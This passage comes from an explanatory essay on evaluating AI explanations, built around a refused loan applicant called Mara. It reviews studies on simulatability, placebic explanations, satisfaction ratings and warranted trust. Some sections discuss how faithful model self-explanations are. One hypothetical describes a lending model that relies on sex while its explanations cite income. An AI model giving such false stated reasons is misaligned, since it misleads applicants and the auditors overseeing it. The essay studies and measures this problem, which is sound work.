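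Cue-based tests have become less useful for measuring faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues call this a "vanishing signal" because newer models seldom fall for the cues, so a test may detect nothing even if the explanations are no more faithful. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful.

Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

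1. A model answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The testers pick a similar case from the same dataset, one that differs in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

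The result is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), where "accuracy" is the share of correct guesses:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation made predictions perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made them worse. NSG divides the gain by the room for improvement because a predictor who is already right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 percentage points.

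Six profiles differ from Mara's in one or two facts, and the lender refuses four of them. Suppose that a predictor with no explanation guesses that they will all get the same answer as Mara, and that a predictor with an explanation takes it literally:

| Explanation of Mara's refusal | Correct guesses out of 6 | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – |
| "You need a high income and no missed payment" | 6 | 1 |
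| "You missed a payment" | 5 | 0.5 |
| "You have lived at one address for too long" | 3 | −0.5 |

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models using five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The gains of 11–37% sound large partly because of the division. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The average NSG also varied widely by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas about driverless cars to 43% on diabetes.

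Some of the shortfall arises because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so inconsistency can't account for most of the shortfall.

Highly misleading explanations, which led all five predictors to the wrong answer, ranged from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. In the task of predicting people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. This suggests that the models were not hiding prejudice. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task. Even so, an applicant who acted on one of these explanations could be harmed by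 it.

### Whether prediction establishes faithfulness

These explanations improve people's predictions much less than they improve models' predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and asked judges to predict a model's answers to altered versions. With explanations from three older models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model judge and about 15 for a stronger one. When 28 people used GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5% by the formula above. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

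The model judge matched the human predictions only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so a good NSG from model predictors doesn't guarantee that applicants would benefit. Hong and Roth used different questions and older models than Mayne and colleagues did, so their figures are not directly comparable. Hong and Roth also state that their results don't show that the explanations are faithful, because an explanation can improve prediction and still be made up afterwards.

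Language models can predict another model's decisions well without seeing an explanation of them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a smaller model would classify texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The smaller model had got half the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when given only the names of the categories. They must have shared at least 40% of the smaller model's errors without seeing any explanation.

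Adding explanations changed little. Two explanations for a choice between dentist, physician and surgeon had the same average score, although one listed words that suggested a dentist, such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and the other listed only words that counted against "dentist", such as "Scholarship" and "Professor".

Hiding the category names behind labels like "Class 0" should force the predictor to use the explanation. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed which label meant "surgeon", and it outperformed every real method. They recommend including such a giveaway in the test as a warning, along with extra cases that the model got wrong.

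This criticism only partly applies to NSG, because NSG subtracts what the predictor could do alone. A predictor that ignores the explanation gets an NSG of about zero, so its prior knowledge can hide the value of a good explanation but can't produce a gain. Giveaways are harder to rule out. A lender's letter that added "we refuse three quarters of applicants" would help someone predict decisions without giving any reason for this one. The obvious remedy, telling the predictor to imitate the model rather than solve the task itself, may not work well. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives its predictor such an instruction, but Poché and colleagues found that telling predictors to simulate the model generally lowered their scores.

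Mayne and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, replacing each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This second model had no information about how the original model had worked, so its explanation was at best an informed guess.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with an outsider's explanations |
|---|---|---|
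| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations beat other models' explanations in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which counts against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model has no access to the process behind its answers. But other models' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain that self-explanations did. Those models may often have guessed correctly, since models trained on similar text may have similar reasons. Even so, most of the gain can't be used to tell whether a model is reporting its reasons or guessing them well.

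Explanations that the model didn't write can also help predictors anticipate its answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a template to turn feature attributions into sentences. When the sentences covered the three most important parts of the input, predictors matched the model's exact answer about 17 percentage points more often.

An explanation can also predict decisions well while giving a false reason. Suppose a lender's model relied on sex but its explanations cited income, and most of the high earners among its applicants were men. The explanations would predict many decisions correctly. Real cases, which Mayne and colleagues prefer for their realism, preserve such correlations. An auditor could break the correlation by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in sex. Edited cases can be unrealistic, however. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier editing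 method produced medically inconsistent patients. Using both real and edited cases would be safer than relying on either alone.

The opposite error is also possible. A printout of every weight in a network is faithful and complete, but its NSG would be zero for anyone who couldn't use it.

Predictive value is therefore good evidence that a model's stated reasons have some connection with what it does next, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful. Mayne and colleagues add that NSG is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where a single bad explanation could do serious harm. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all existing measures as proxies, because there is no gold standard for a model's underlying reasoning.

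Mara's lender can check each sentence of its letter against the formula. "Your income and address counted in your favour" is true of her score, but it explains almost nothing about the refusal, because with a missed payment on her record neither fact could have changed the result. If the lender let a language model decide instead, it would have no such formula, and could only test whether the model's decisions in other cases were consistent with the stated reasons.

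## Testing understandability, and why satisfied readers are not evidence of it

Every sentence of Mara's letter could match the formula, and she could still have no idea what to do next. Whether she understands the letter depends on her as well as the text, so the lender has to test readers and can't just compare the letter with the formula. Many researchers instead ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they think they understood it, which is easier.

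### What a reader should be able to do

Nobody can directly observe whether Mara has understood, so *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) defines understanding by what a person can do. It describes six groups of abilities, using a hiring system as its example. The examples in the table are adapted to Mara's lender.

| Ability | Meaning | Example |
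|---|---|---|
| Recognising | knowing what a piece of information refers to | Mara knows that 60 is her score and 70 was the pass mark |
| Assessing | judging when an output is inadequate | Mara notices that the lender has recorded a missed payment she never missed |
| Predicting | anticipating what the system will do | Mara expects another refusal if she misses another payment |
| Intervening | acting on the system to reach a goal | Mara works out that a year without a missed payment will get her the loan |
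| Explaining | giving the causes of an output, or describing how the parts work together | a loan officer tells Mara how income and payments combine |
| Designing | specifying a whole system that meets given requirements | a developer writes a formula that is accurate and fair enough |

The abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, though Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. The order isn't strict, since someone may be able to explain how a system reached an output without knowing enough about the subject to judge whether the output was reasonable.

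Nobody needs all six abilities. In the hiring example, April, a rejected applicant, needs to predict and intervene if she wants an interview next time. To hold the company to account, she has to be able to assess the rejection, and she may also need a hiring manager who can explain it. Mara likewise needs to predict the next decision, say what would change it, and spot an error in the current one. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model but generally the worst at correcting its big mistake. A score on one test therefore can't support a general claim that readers "understand".

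Researchers had already tested most of these abilities separately. Speith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked out a decision tree's output for a given case, and others in which people chose between equally accurate models or looked for the source of a model's failures. They know of no experiment that has tested the ability to design.

The philosopher Krishnan objects that abilities result from making a system interpretable and are not what interpretability is. A similar objection applies to understanding, because someone could understand a letter perfectly but be unable to put it into words. Speith and colleagues reply that they want an account of understanding that is useful for this field, not a complete definition. That seems enough for Mara's purposes, since understanding won't help her get a loan unless she can act on it.

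People can also appear to have an ability they lack. They can repeat an explanation without understanding it, or guess correctly, which is easy when the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse". Speith and colleagues suggest asking people to put the explanation in their own words and to make predictions about a range of altered cases. They also rule out self-reports, because these can't distinguish the ability from the feeling of having it.

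Krishnan would rather drop the concept of understanding and check directly for whatever people want from it, such as fairness. This works for some goals. A lender that wanted to help refused applicants get loans later could count how many of them do. But it would have to wait at least a year, and Mara might still fail to get a loan for reasons unrelated to the letter, such as losing her job. Asking her what she would need to change tests whether she understood the letter and takes a few minutes.

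### A simulation test on the eight profiles

In a human simulation test, people predict what the system will do. (The normalized simulatability gain applies the same idea with a language model as the predictor.) A lender could run one as follows:

1. Recruit people like the intended readers and divide them at random into groups. One group will get the explanation, another no explanation, and a third a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but adds no information.
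2. Show every group the same cases and decisions, so that the explanations are the only difference.
3. Ask everyone to predict the decisions on cases they haven't seen.
4. Ask what change would reverse each refusal, and include some wrong decisions for people to spot.
5. Score the answers against the real system and compare the groups.
6. Ask people how satisfied they were, and report the answers separately.

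The unseen cases matter because people can remember a decision without understanding it. Whether people should keep the explanation during the test depends on how it will be used. Mara can reread her letter before she reapplies, so people testing the letter should be able to reread it too. A loan officer who has to recognise the system's mistakes quickly should take the test without the explanation.

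Suppose the lender shows everyone Mara's application and its refusal, then asks about the other seven profiles, of which it refuses five and approves two. The placebic letter reads "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending standards", an answer that Regulation B rules out. Assume that people who learn nothing expect the lender to refuse everyone, as it refused Mara, and that the others take their letter literally.

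| What people read | Refusals predicted (of 5) | Approvals predicted (of 2) | Total (of 7) | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| The placebic letter | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| "You missed a payment" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 80% |
| "You need a high income and no missed payment" | 5 | 2 | 7 | 100% |

Readers who were told "You missed a payment" learned something true about payments but applied it too widely, expecting approval for the two profiles with a low income and a clean record. A lender that reported only the totals would wrongly conclude that the explanation taught them nothing. The last column distinguishes applying a lesson too widely from learning nothing, because it gives refusals and approvals equal weight, so nobody can do well by always guessing "refuse".

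Readers who know only about the missed payment find it harder to say what refused applicants would need to change to get a loan. Of the five refused applicants they haven't seen, two need a higher income, one needs a clean payment record, and two need both. These readers get one of the five right, while readers of the full rule get all five. The shorter explanation might therefore justify a claim that applicants can predict many of the lender's decisions, but not a claim that they know how to get a loan.

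To test whether people can spot errors, the lender could include the applicant whose payment record had a gap that the program filled with a zero. A letter that cites a missed payment lets him see that something is wrong, but the placebic letter does not. The lender should also count false alarms, because a person who challenges every refusal will catch every mistake without understanding the letter.

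Some cases are too easy to test understanding. Mara's EU reply states that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, so a correct prediction for profile 111 shows only that someone read the reply. Profile 110 is a better test. Even a careful reader might get it wrong, because the reply doesn't make clear whether a high income and a clean record are enough without five years at one address. The lender could fix this by adding a sentence that says whether they are.

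### The photocopier queue

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In its best-known experiment, a researcher asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. According to Weller, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which was presumably true of everyone in the queue, 93% agreed.

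Empty explanations worked this well only for small requests. Ellen Langer and her co-authors also tried larger ones, and found that people were less willing to accept an uninformative reason. They proposed that people pay attention to the content of a reason only when something prompts them to.

The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of the paper that reported the experiment, including unsceptical mentions in applied journals. It also pointed to a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first of Folkes's four studies, which had 82 participants, people's willingness to let someone go first depended on the kind of reason they heard, which suggests that they were listening.

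A refused loan matters much more than a short wait for a photocopier, so the results for the larger requests are the better guide to how Mara would react. They suggest that she would read an empty letter critically. Also, the experiment measured whether people went along with a request, which they can do without being satisfied or understanding anything.

### Choosing a pension age

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested placebic explanations on the decision of when to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Most people find this decision hard. Claiming later brings larger but fewer monthly payments, and married couples have to consider each other's benefits. An online calculator supplied the best age in each case. Participants had to match its answer to do well, so the task was close to a simulation test.

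The 189 participants were US residents recruited online, in three groups of 63. They first had 7.5 minutes for ten practice cases, each giving the people's base benefits, ages and lifespans. After each answer, everyone saw the best ages and the size of their error. Two groups also got an explanation that the researchers had written by hand. For a single person who should claim at 70, the placebic version was that claiming at 70 produced the most benefits in the long run. The informative version explained that this person had a long lifespan and would gain from larger monthly payments.

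Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations, for a bonus that depended on accuracy. The table gives the average error per choice, in years:

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

These are the comparisons between groups in the test:

| Comparison | Error | Bonus pay |
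|---|---|---|
| Informative and placebic | informative better (p = 0.0025) | informative better (p = 0.0075) |
| Informative and none | no significant difference (p = 0.073) | informative better (p = 0.036) |
| Placebic and none | no significant difference (p = 0.47) | no significant difference (p = 0.85) |

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two groups are alike, so Shymanski and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is smaller than a margin the researchers choose. The placebic group's results matched those of the group with no explanations to within half a year for error and a tenth of the maximum for the bonus.

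The case for the informative explanations is weaker than the comparison with placebic ones suggests. They cut the average error by 0.53 years compared with placebic explanations, but by only 0.35 years compared with none, because the placebic group happened to do slightly worse than the group that got no explanations. Without that last group, the study would have overstated the benefit. The informative explanations look better when measured by the bonus, possibly because of how it was calculated. Each year of error cost a quarter of the bonus for that choice, so an error of four years lost all of it and a larger error lost no more. The informative explanations may have produced more answers that were nearly right without preventing the very bad ones.

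The participants' ratings did not reflect any of this. At the end, they rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent in the two groups that got explanations, within a margin of half a point (p = 0.048). Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.099). The two groups that got explanations also did not differ significantly in how helpful they found them (p = 0.091), but the researchers could not show that these ratings were equivalent either.

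A lender that relied on the first of these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the informative explanations. But the rating was based on three rather undemanding statements. Two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, and only one mentioned the agent's explanations, so it isn't very surprising that people enjoyed both agents equally. The result also only just met the usual threshold for equivalence, and a repeat of the experiment could easily fail to meet it.

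Some ratings did follow performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39 between rating and error) and rated the explanations higher (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). The statements about practice concerned how prepared people felt for the test, so they were closer to understanding than the statements about enjoyment. But participants had seen their error and bonus after each test case, feedback that a refused applicant doesn't get, so they may simply have remembered how well they did.

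The experiment also challenges the common assumption that people prefer a placebic, or empty, explanation to none. Shymanski and colleagues had expected this preference, but the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied with the practice than the group with no explanations (p = 0.61). The experiment shows that people's satisfaction with the agent did not help to distinguish useful explanations from useless ones, but not that any text will please people.

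### The same comparison with chess puzzles

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment by the same three researchers. They taught online workers two chess tactics, forks and pins. When people chose a wrong move in a practice puzzle, a program recommended the best one. The placebic explanation was that the move was the most advantageous, which people could already tell from the recommendation. The informative explanation might be that the move used a pawn to attack the king and a rook at once.

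People got higher scores for solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves:

| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic explanations | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative explanations | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, the informative group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than the group with no explanations. The three kinds of rating again showed no significant differences. The placebic group had the best scores in practice and the worst in the test. The researchers suspect that empty explanations gave people confidence they couldn't sustain on their own.

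This experiment is weaker evidence than the pension one. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This excluded many people who may have learned nothing, and left only 70 participants. The screen also blurred around each new message, so people with explanations were interrupted more often, which may have annoyed them. Still, in both experiments, informative explanations led to better test results than placebic ones, and the ratings did not reflect this difference.

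### Ranges instead of single counterfactuals

If ordinary explanations help people only a little, a better kind might help more. A counterfactual usually gives one alternative, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each fact, for example an income between £45,000 and £50,000, so it covers many alternatives at once. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two kinds on house prices, along with SHAP scores and no explanation. Each of their 236 participants got one of the four and went through three stages:

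1. For 20 houses, they saw ten facts, the model's price and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For 20 more, they saw only the facts, and estimated both the true price and the price the model would give.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the model set the price or to do it themselves.

In the first stage, people with interval counterfactuals came closer to the true price than people with no explanation (p < 0.05). People with single counterfactuals or SHAP scores did not do significantly better than those with none. In the last stage, people with interval counterfactuals also chose the model more often than the control group did, but only when they could see all ten facts about a house, and not in the half of the cases where the experimenters hid three.

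Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are superior and improve understanding of the model. The second stage of their study tests this most directly, and there the groups did not differ significantly in predicting the model's price. The first stage is doubtful evidence of understanding because participants could see the model's price. People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, so an explanation could have reduced their errors by persuading them to stay close to the model's price, without helping them understand the model.

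The claim of superiority also goes too far. Although only the interval group beat the control group, the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. A lender could reasonably try ranges in its letters, since they might help applicants plan, but this experiment doesn't show that ranges would make applicants better at predicting its decisions.

The second stage is still worth copying in other tests. Participants estimate both the true price and the model's price, which separates what they know about houses from what they know about the model. Mara's lender could ask people both whether an applicant is likely to repay and whether the system will approve the loan. Someone who always gives the same answer to both may be relying on common sense rather than the explanation.

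### What people believe they understand

Robert Hoffman and his co-authors developed a widely cited questionnaire that measures satisfaction with explanations. Shymanski and colleagues, who adapted it, report that Hoffman's team checked nine questions for content validity, meaning whether they cover the right subject. That check is worth doing, but it can show only that the questions are about satisfaction, not that satisfied readers understand the explanation.

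People are poor judges of their own understanding. Speith and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams. The participants had systematically overestimated how well they understood the objects, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI. According to Shymanski and colleagues, people who saw inadequate explanations of single decisions overestimated their understanding, especially if they were not experts in the subject, and rated it lower after taking a test.

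Mara's letter also explains a single decision, so she could easily have the same illusion. If the lender asks applicants how well they understood, it should at least wait until they have tried to make some predictions.

Better questionnaires do not remove the problem. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed six statements to measure how predictable people find a system, such as "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." They took more care than most, starting with 60 candidate statements, consulting experts, interviewing potential users, and testing the statements on 200 people.

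They then compared the ratings with a prediction test on another 200 people. The system classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. It handled negation badly and labeled "Wasn't good" as positive. Participants saw 20 reviews with the system's labels, half of which were wrong, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. Because the system made so many mistakes, people couldn't predict its labels just by judging the sentences correctly themselves.

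The correlation between the ratings and the number of correct predictions was 0.05, which is practically nothing (p = 0.48). Different changes to the system or its explanations affected each of them:

| Change | Perceived predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A coloured heatmap of the important words instead of a bar chart | higher | no significant difference |
| Random noise added to the word scores | no significant difference | fewer |

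The heatmap and the bar chart contained the same information, so a designer could raise the ratings just by changing the format. The noise made the system harder to predict, but people did not report finding it less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people felt they understood the system because they had their own opinion of each review. The same could happen with loans, since most people have some idea of what makes a reliable borrower.

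Schuff and colleagues did find that higher ratings went with moderately better predictions (p = 0.01) in a more flexible statistical model that also accounted for factors such as trust and time spent. That is a reason to study such ratings further. But a lender that looked only at applicants' average rating would be relying on the raw relationship, which was almost zero.

Researchers still run experiments that measure only what people believe. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts produced by methods such as SHAP and LIME, in seven scenarios that included credit risk. Everyone saw each chart both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and stated trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 points.

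These increases are probably real. The researchers registered their plan in advance, perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and an earlier sample of 63 people who read text from an older model gave similar results. Some of these charts are very hard to read without help, so people may well have learned something from the text. But the researchers did not ask them to predict a decision or find an error. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks, especially where the stakes are high.

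Their experiment also had no placebic text, meaning equally fluent text that added nothing about the model. The generated explanations named the type of chart, described how to read it, offered an analogy and ended with the chart's practical benefits. In the scenario about faulty circuit boards, the text said that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find more defects. That is a reason to think well of the heatmap, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the model works. A third condition with placebic text would have shown how much of the increase came from the information.

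### When ratings are worth having

Satisfaction still matters. Mara has had bad news, and a cold or confusing letter makes her experience worse even if she can eventually work out what it means. She may also give up before she reaches the useful part. A lender can reasonably want applicants to feel that it has answered them properly, and it can only find out whether they do by asking them.

Schuff and colleagues similarly argue for measuring perceptions alongside performance, using an example from teaching. Students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. A test alone would not have shown that feeling, which could put students off a better way of learning. Mara might likewise learn more from a letter that makes her work through an example, but like it less. If the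 lender measured both her understanding and her satisfaction, it could keep the example and make it easier to follow.

Shymanski and colleagues even see a place for placebic explanations. A patient may want to know that a recommended drug treats their illness without wanting the chemistry. Such an explanation is reasonable when the person only wants a quick check and has nothing further to work out, but it doesn't suit a refused applicant, who has to decide what to do next.

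Satisfaction is safest to use as the last criterion. The lender could write several letters, discard any that are false or fail the simulation test, and send the remaining letter that applicants like best. It could then truthfully report both results. If it chose by satisfaction first, it might discard the only letter that helped people get a loan.

Ratings can also help the lender choose its words. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire on how well people think they understand the facts that a model uses, and refined it with 1,440 participants. In their example, a refused applicant learns that her "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. Rossberg and colleagues say that the questionnaire measures perceived understanding,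 not comprehension. Low ratings may still be a good enough guide to wording. People tend to overestimate their understanding, so a lender should take it seriously when they admit that a word means nothing to them.

It may also matter who gives the ratings. Shymanski and colleagues point to evidence that ratings from experts in the subject are more informative, and call for more research on this. Their own participants were nearly all beginners. A loan officer who has seen thousands of applications might notice that an explanation leaves out something important, whereas Mara has nothing to compare it with.

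Knowing about AI may not have the same effect. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without a background in AI all placed unwarranted faith in explanations that contained numbers. A data scientist's approval of a printout full of SHAP scores is therefore weak evidence that the printout is understandable. To find out whether its loan officers are better judges, the lender could have them rate several explanations and then take the simulation test with each. If the explanations they rate highly are also the ones that help them predict decisions and catch errors, the lender could use their ratings to screen new explanations for loan officers, but applicants would still need a separate test.

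## Testing trust against trustworthiness

A loan officer who passes the simulation test by predicting every decision the formula makes could still follow it when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. The lender's promise that "customers can trust it" therefore needs evidence both of how people act on the formula's decisions and of whether the formula is trustworthy.

### Warranted trust

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call the two "entirely disentangled", since people can trust a bad system or ignore a good one.

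They also hold that a sensible discussion of trust in a system must specify what people trust it to do, which they call a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Mara's lender might want people to trust its formula to predict who will repay, or to treat men and women alike, and evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the other. Trust also depends on the conditions. In an example from *Contextual Trust*, someone lends a car to a newly licensed friend, who drives the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. After that, the friend may still drive alone in the suburbs but not in the city. A lender's formula might likewise work for salaried people but not for the self-employed.

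Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, someone could test this by making the system worse and checking whether people trust it less. Suppose loan officers trust the formula because the software looks expensive. If the lender secretly replaced the formula with a random one, the screens would look the same and the officers would trust it just as much, so their trust is unwarranted. This is true even if the current formula is excellent, although their trust then does no harm until the formula gets worse.

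A system's reasoning or its record can justify trusting it. An explanation helps readers judge the reasoning only if they understand it and already have a sound idea of what good reasoning looks like. A loan officer may know that missed payments often precede a default and can check a lending formula against that knowledge, but many applicants can't. A record of correct decisions can justify trust without any explanation.

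Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk. A loan officer who follows the formula risks approving someone who then defaults. If researchers ask people whether they trust a model on a task where nothing bad can happen to them, the answers measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

### Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

Trust is an attitude, but reliance is an action that others can observe, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out. When an officer reviews one of the system's decisions, there are four possible outcomes:

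| | Officer follows the system | Officer overrules the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | appropriate | underreliance |
| System is wrong | overreliance | appropriate |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. It takes two numbers to measure this, because an officer can do well at one half and badly at the other. Suppose three officers each review the same 100 decisions, of which 80 are right:

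| Officer | Right decisions followed (of 80) | Wrong decisions followed (of 20) | Share of followed decisions that were wrong | Final decisions that are right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Often overrules | 60 | 5 | 8% | 75 |
| Overrules selectively | 72 | 10 | 12% | 82 |

The officer who always follows the system would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire, but adds nothing to the system. The officer who often overrules it catches most of its mistakes but also reverses 20 good decisions, so the lender would do better without that officer. Only the selective officer improves on the system.

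The share of followed decisions that were wrong is sometimes called the false-trust rate. It depends on the system as well as the person. Write *r* for the share of right answers that people accept, *w* for the share of wrong answers they accept, and *q* for the share of all answers that are wrong. Then

false-trust rate = *qw* ÷ (*qw* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

If the system were wrong half the time, the officer who always follows it would have a false-trust rate of 50% instead of 20%, even though the officer's behavior would be the same. The rate can also fall because people accept more right answers, even if they accept more wrong ones too. It is therefore safer to report *r* and *w*. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that Schemmer and colleagues also proposed measuring reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately.

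An officer can also agree with the formula without relying on it, if she would have refused Mara anyway. A good test therefore asks for the officer's own verdict before showing the system's. Reliance doesn't always come from trust, either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may also accept a wrong answer by mistake, or to avoid responsibility for the outcome. If an officer follows the formula because managers punish anyone who overrules a refusal on a loan that later defaults, a better explanation won't help much.

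A lender also seldom knows which of its refusals were wrong. It never sees, for example, whether Mara would have repaid. Researchers usually avoid this problem by testing people on questions with known answers.

### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Most research has measured trust without checking whether the system deserved it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a pooled correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared is about 0.04).

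Atf and Lewis call this result "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It falls between 0.1 and 0.3, the range they define as weak. The narrow interval describes only the average, so it makes the result look more uniform than it is. The studies varied much more than chance would explain. If the estimate of that variation is about right, the true correlation would be near zero in some settings and almost 0.4 in others. A lender therefore can't assume its own explanations would have the average effect.

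The data also have some weaknesses. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, while the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, which don't normally produce a correlation. The analysis also mainly covers older kinds of AI, not language models.

Even a much stronger correlation would not show that the trust was deserved. Imagine that one lender has an excellent formula and another approves people at random. Each sends a clear letter to half of its applicants and a vague one to the rest, and everyone who gets the clear letter trusts the system while nobody else does. The correlation between clear letters and trust would be perfect for both lenders, but only the first lender's system deserves any trust. A survey would be even harder to interpret if better lenders tended to write better letters, since a larger budget could explain both the letters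 and the trust.

A weak correlation could even mean that explanations are working as they should. If they led people to trust the good lender more and the random one less, a study that pooled the two might find no correlation. The pooled figure of 0.196 is consistent with this, but also with explanations having little effect on anybody.

### Exam problems that the AI often got wrong

Palod and colleagues tested whether people's trust in an AI's answers was deserved. They used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and recruited high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had a small incentive to be accurate, as each correct judgement earned a 25-cent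 bonus.

There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning text that the AI, DeepSeek R1, had generated before answering
- a summary of that text
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct
- arguments for and against the answer

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust rate | Correct judgements |
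|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column uses the figures from the paper's appendix, which differ slightly from those in its main text.)

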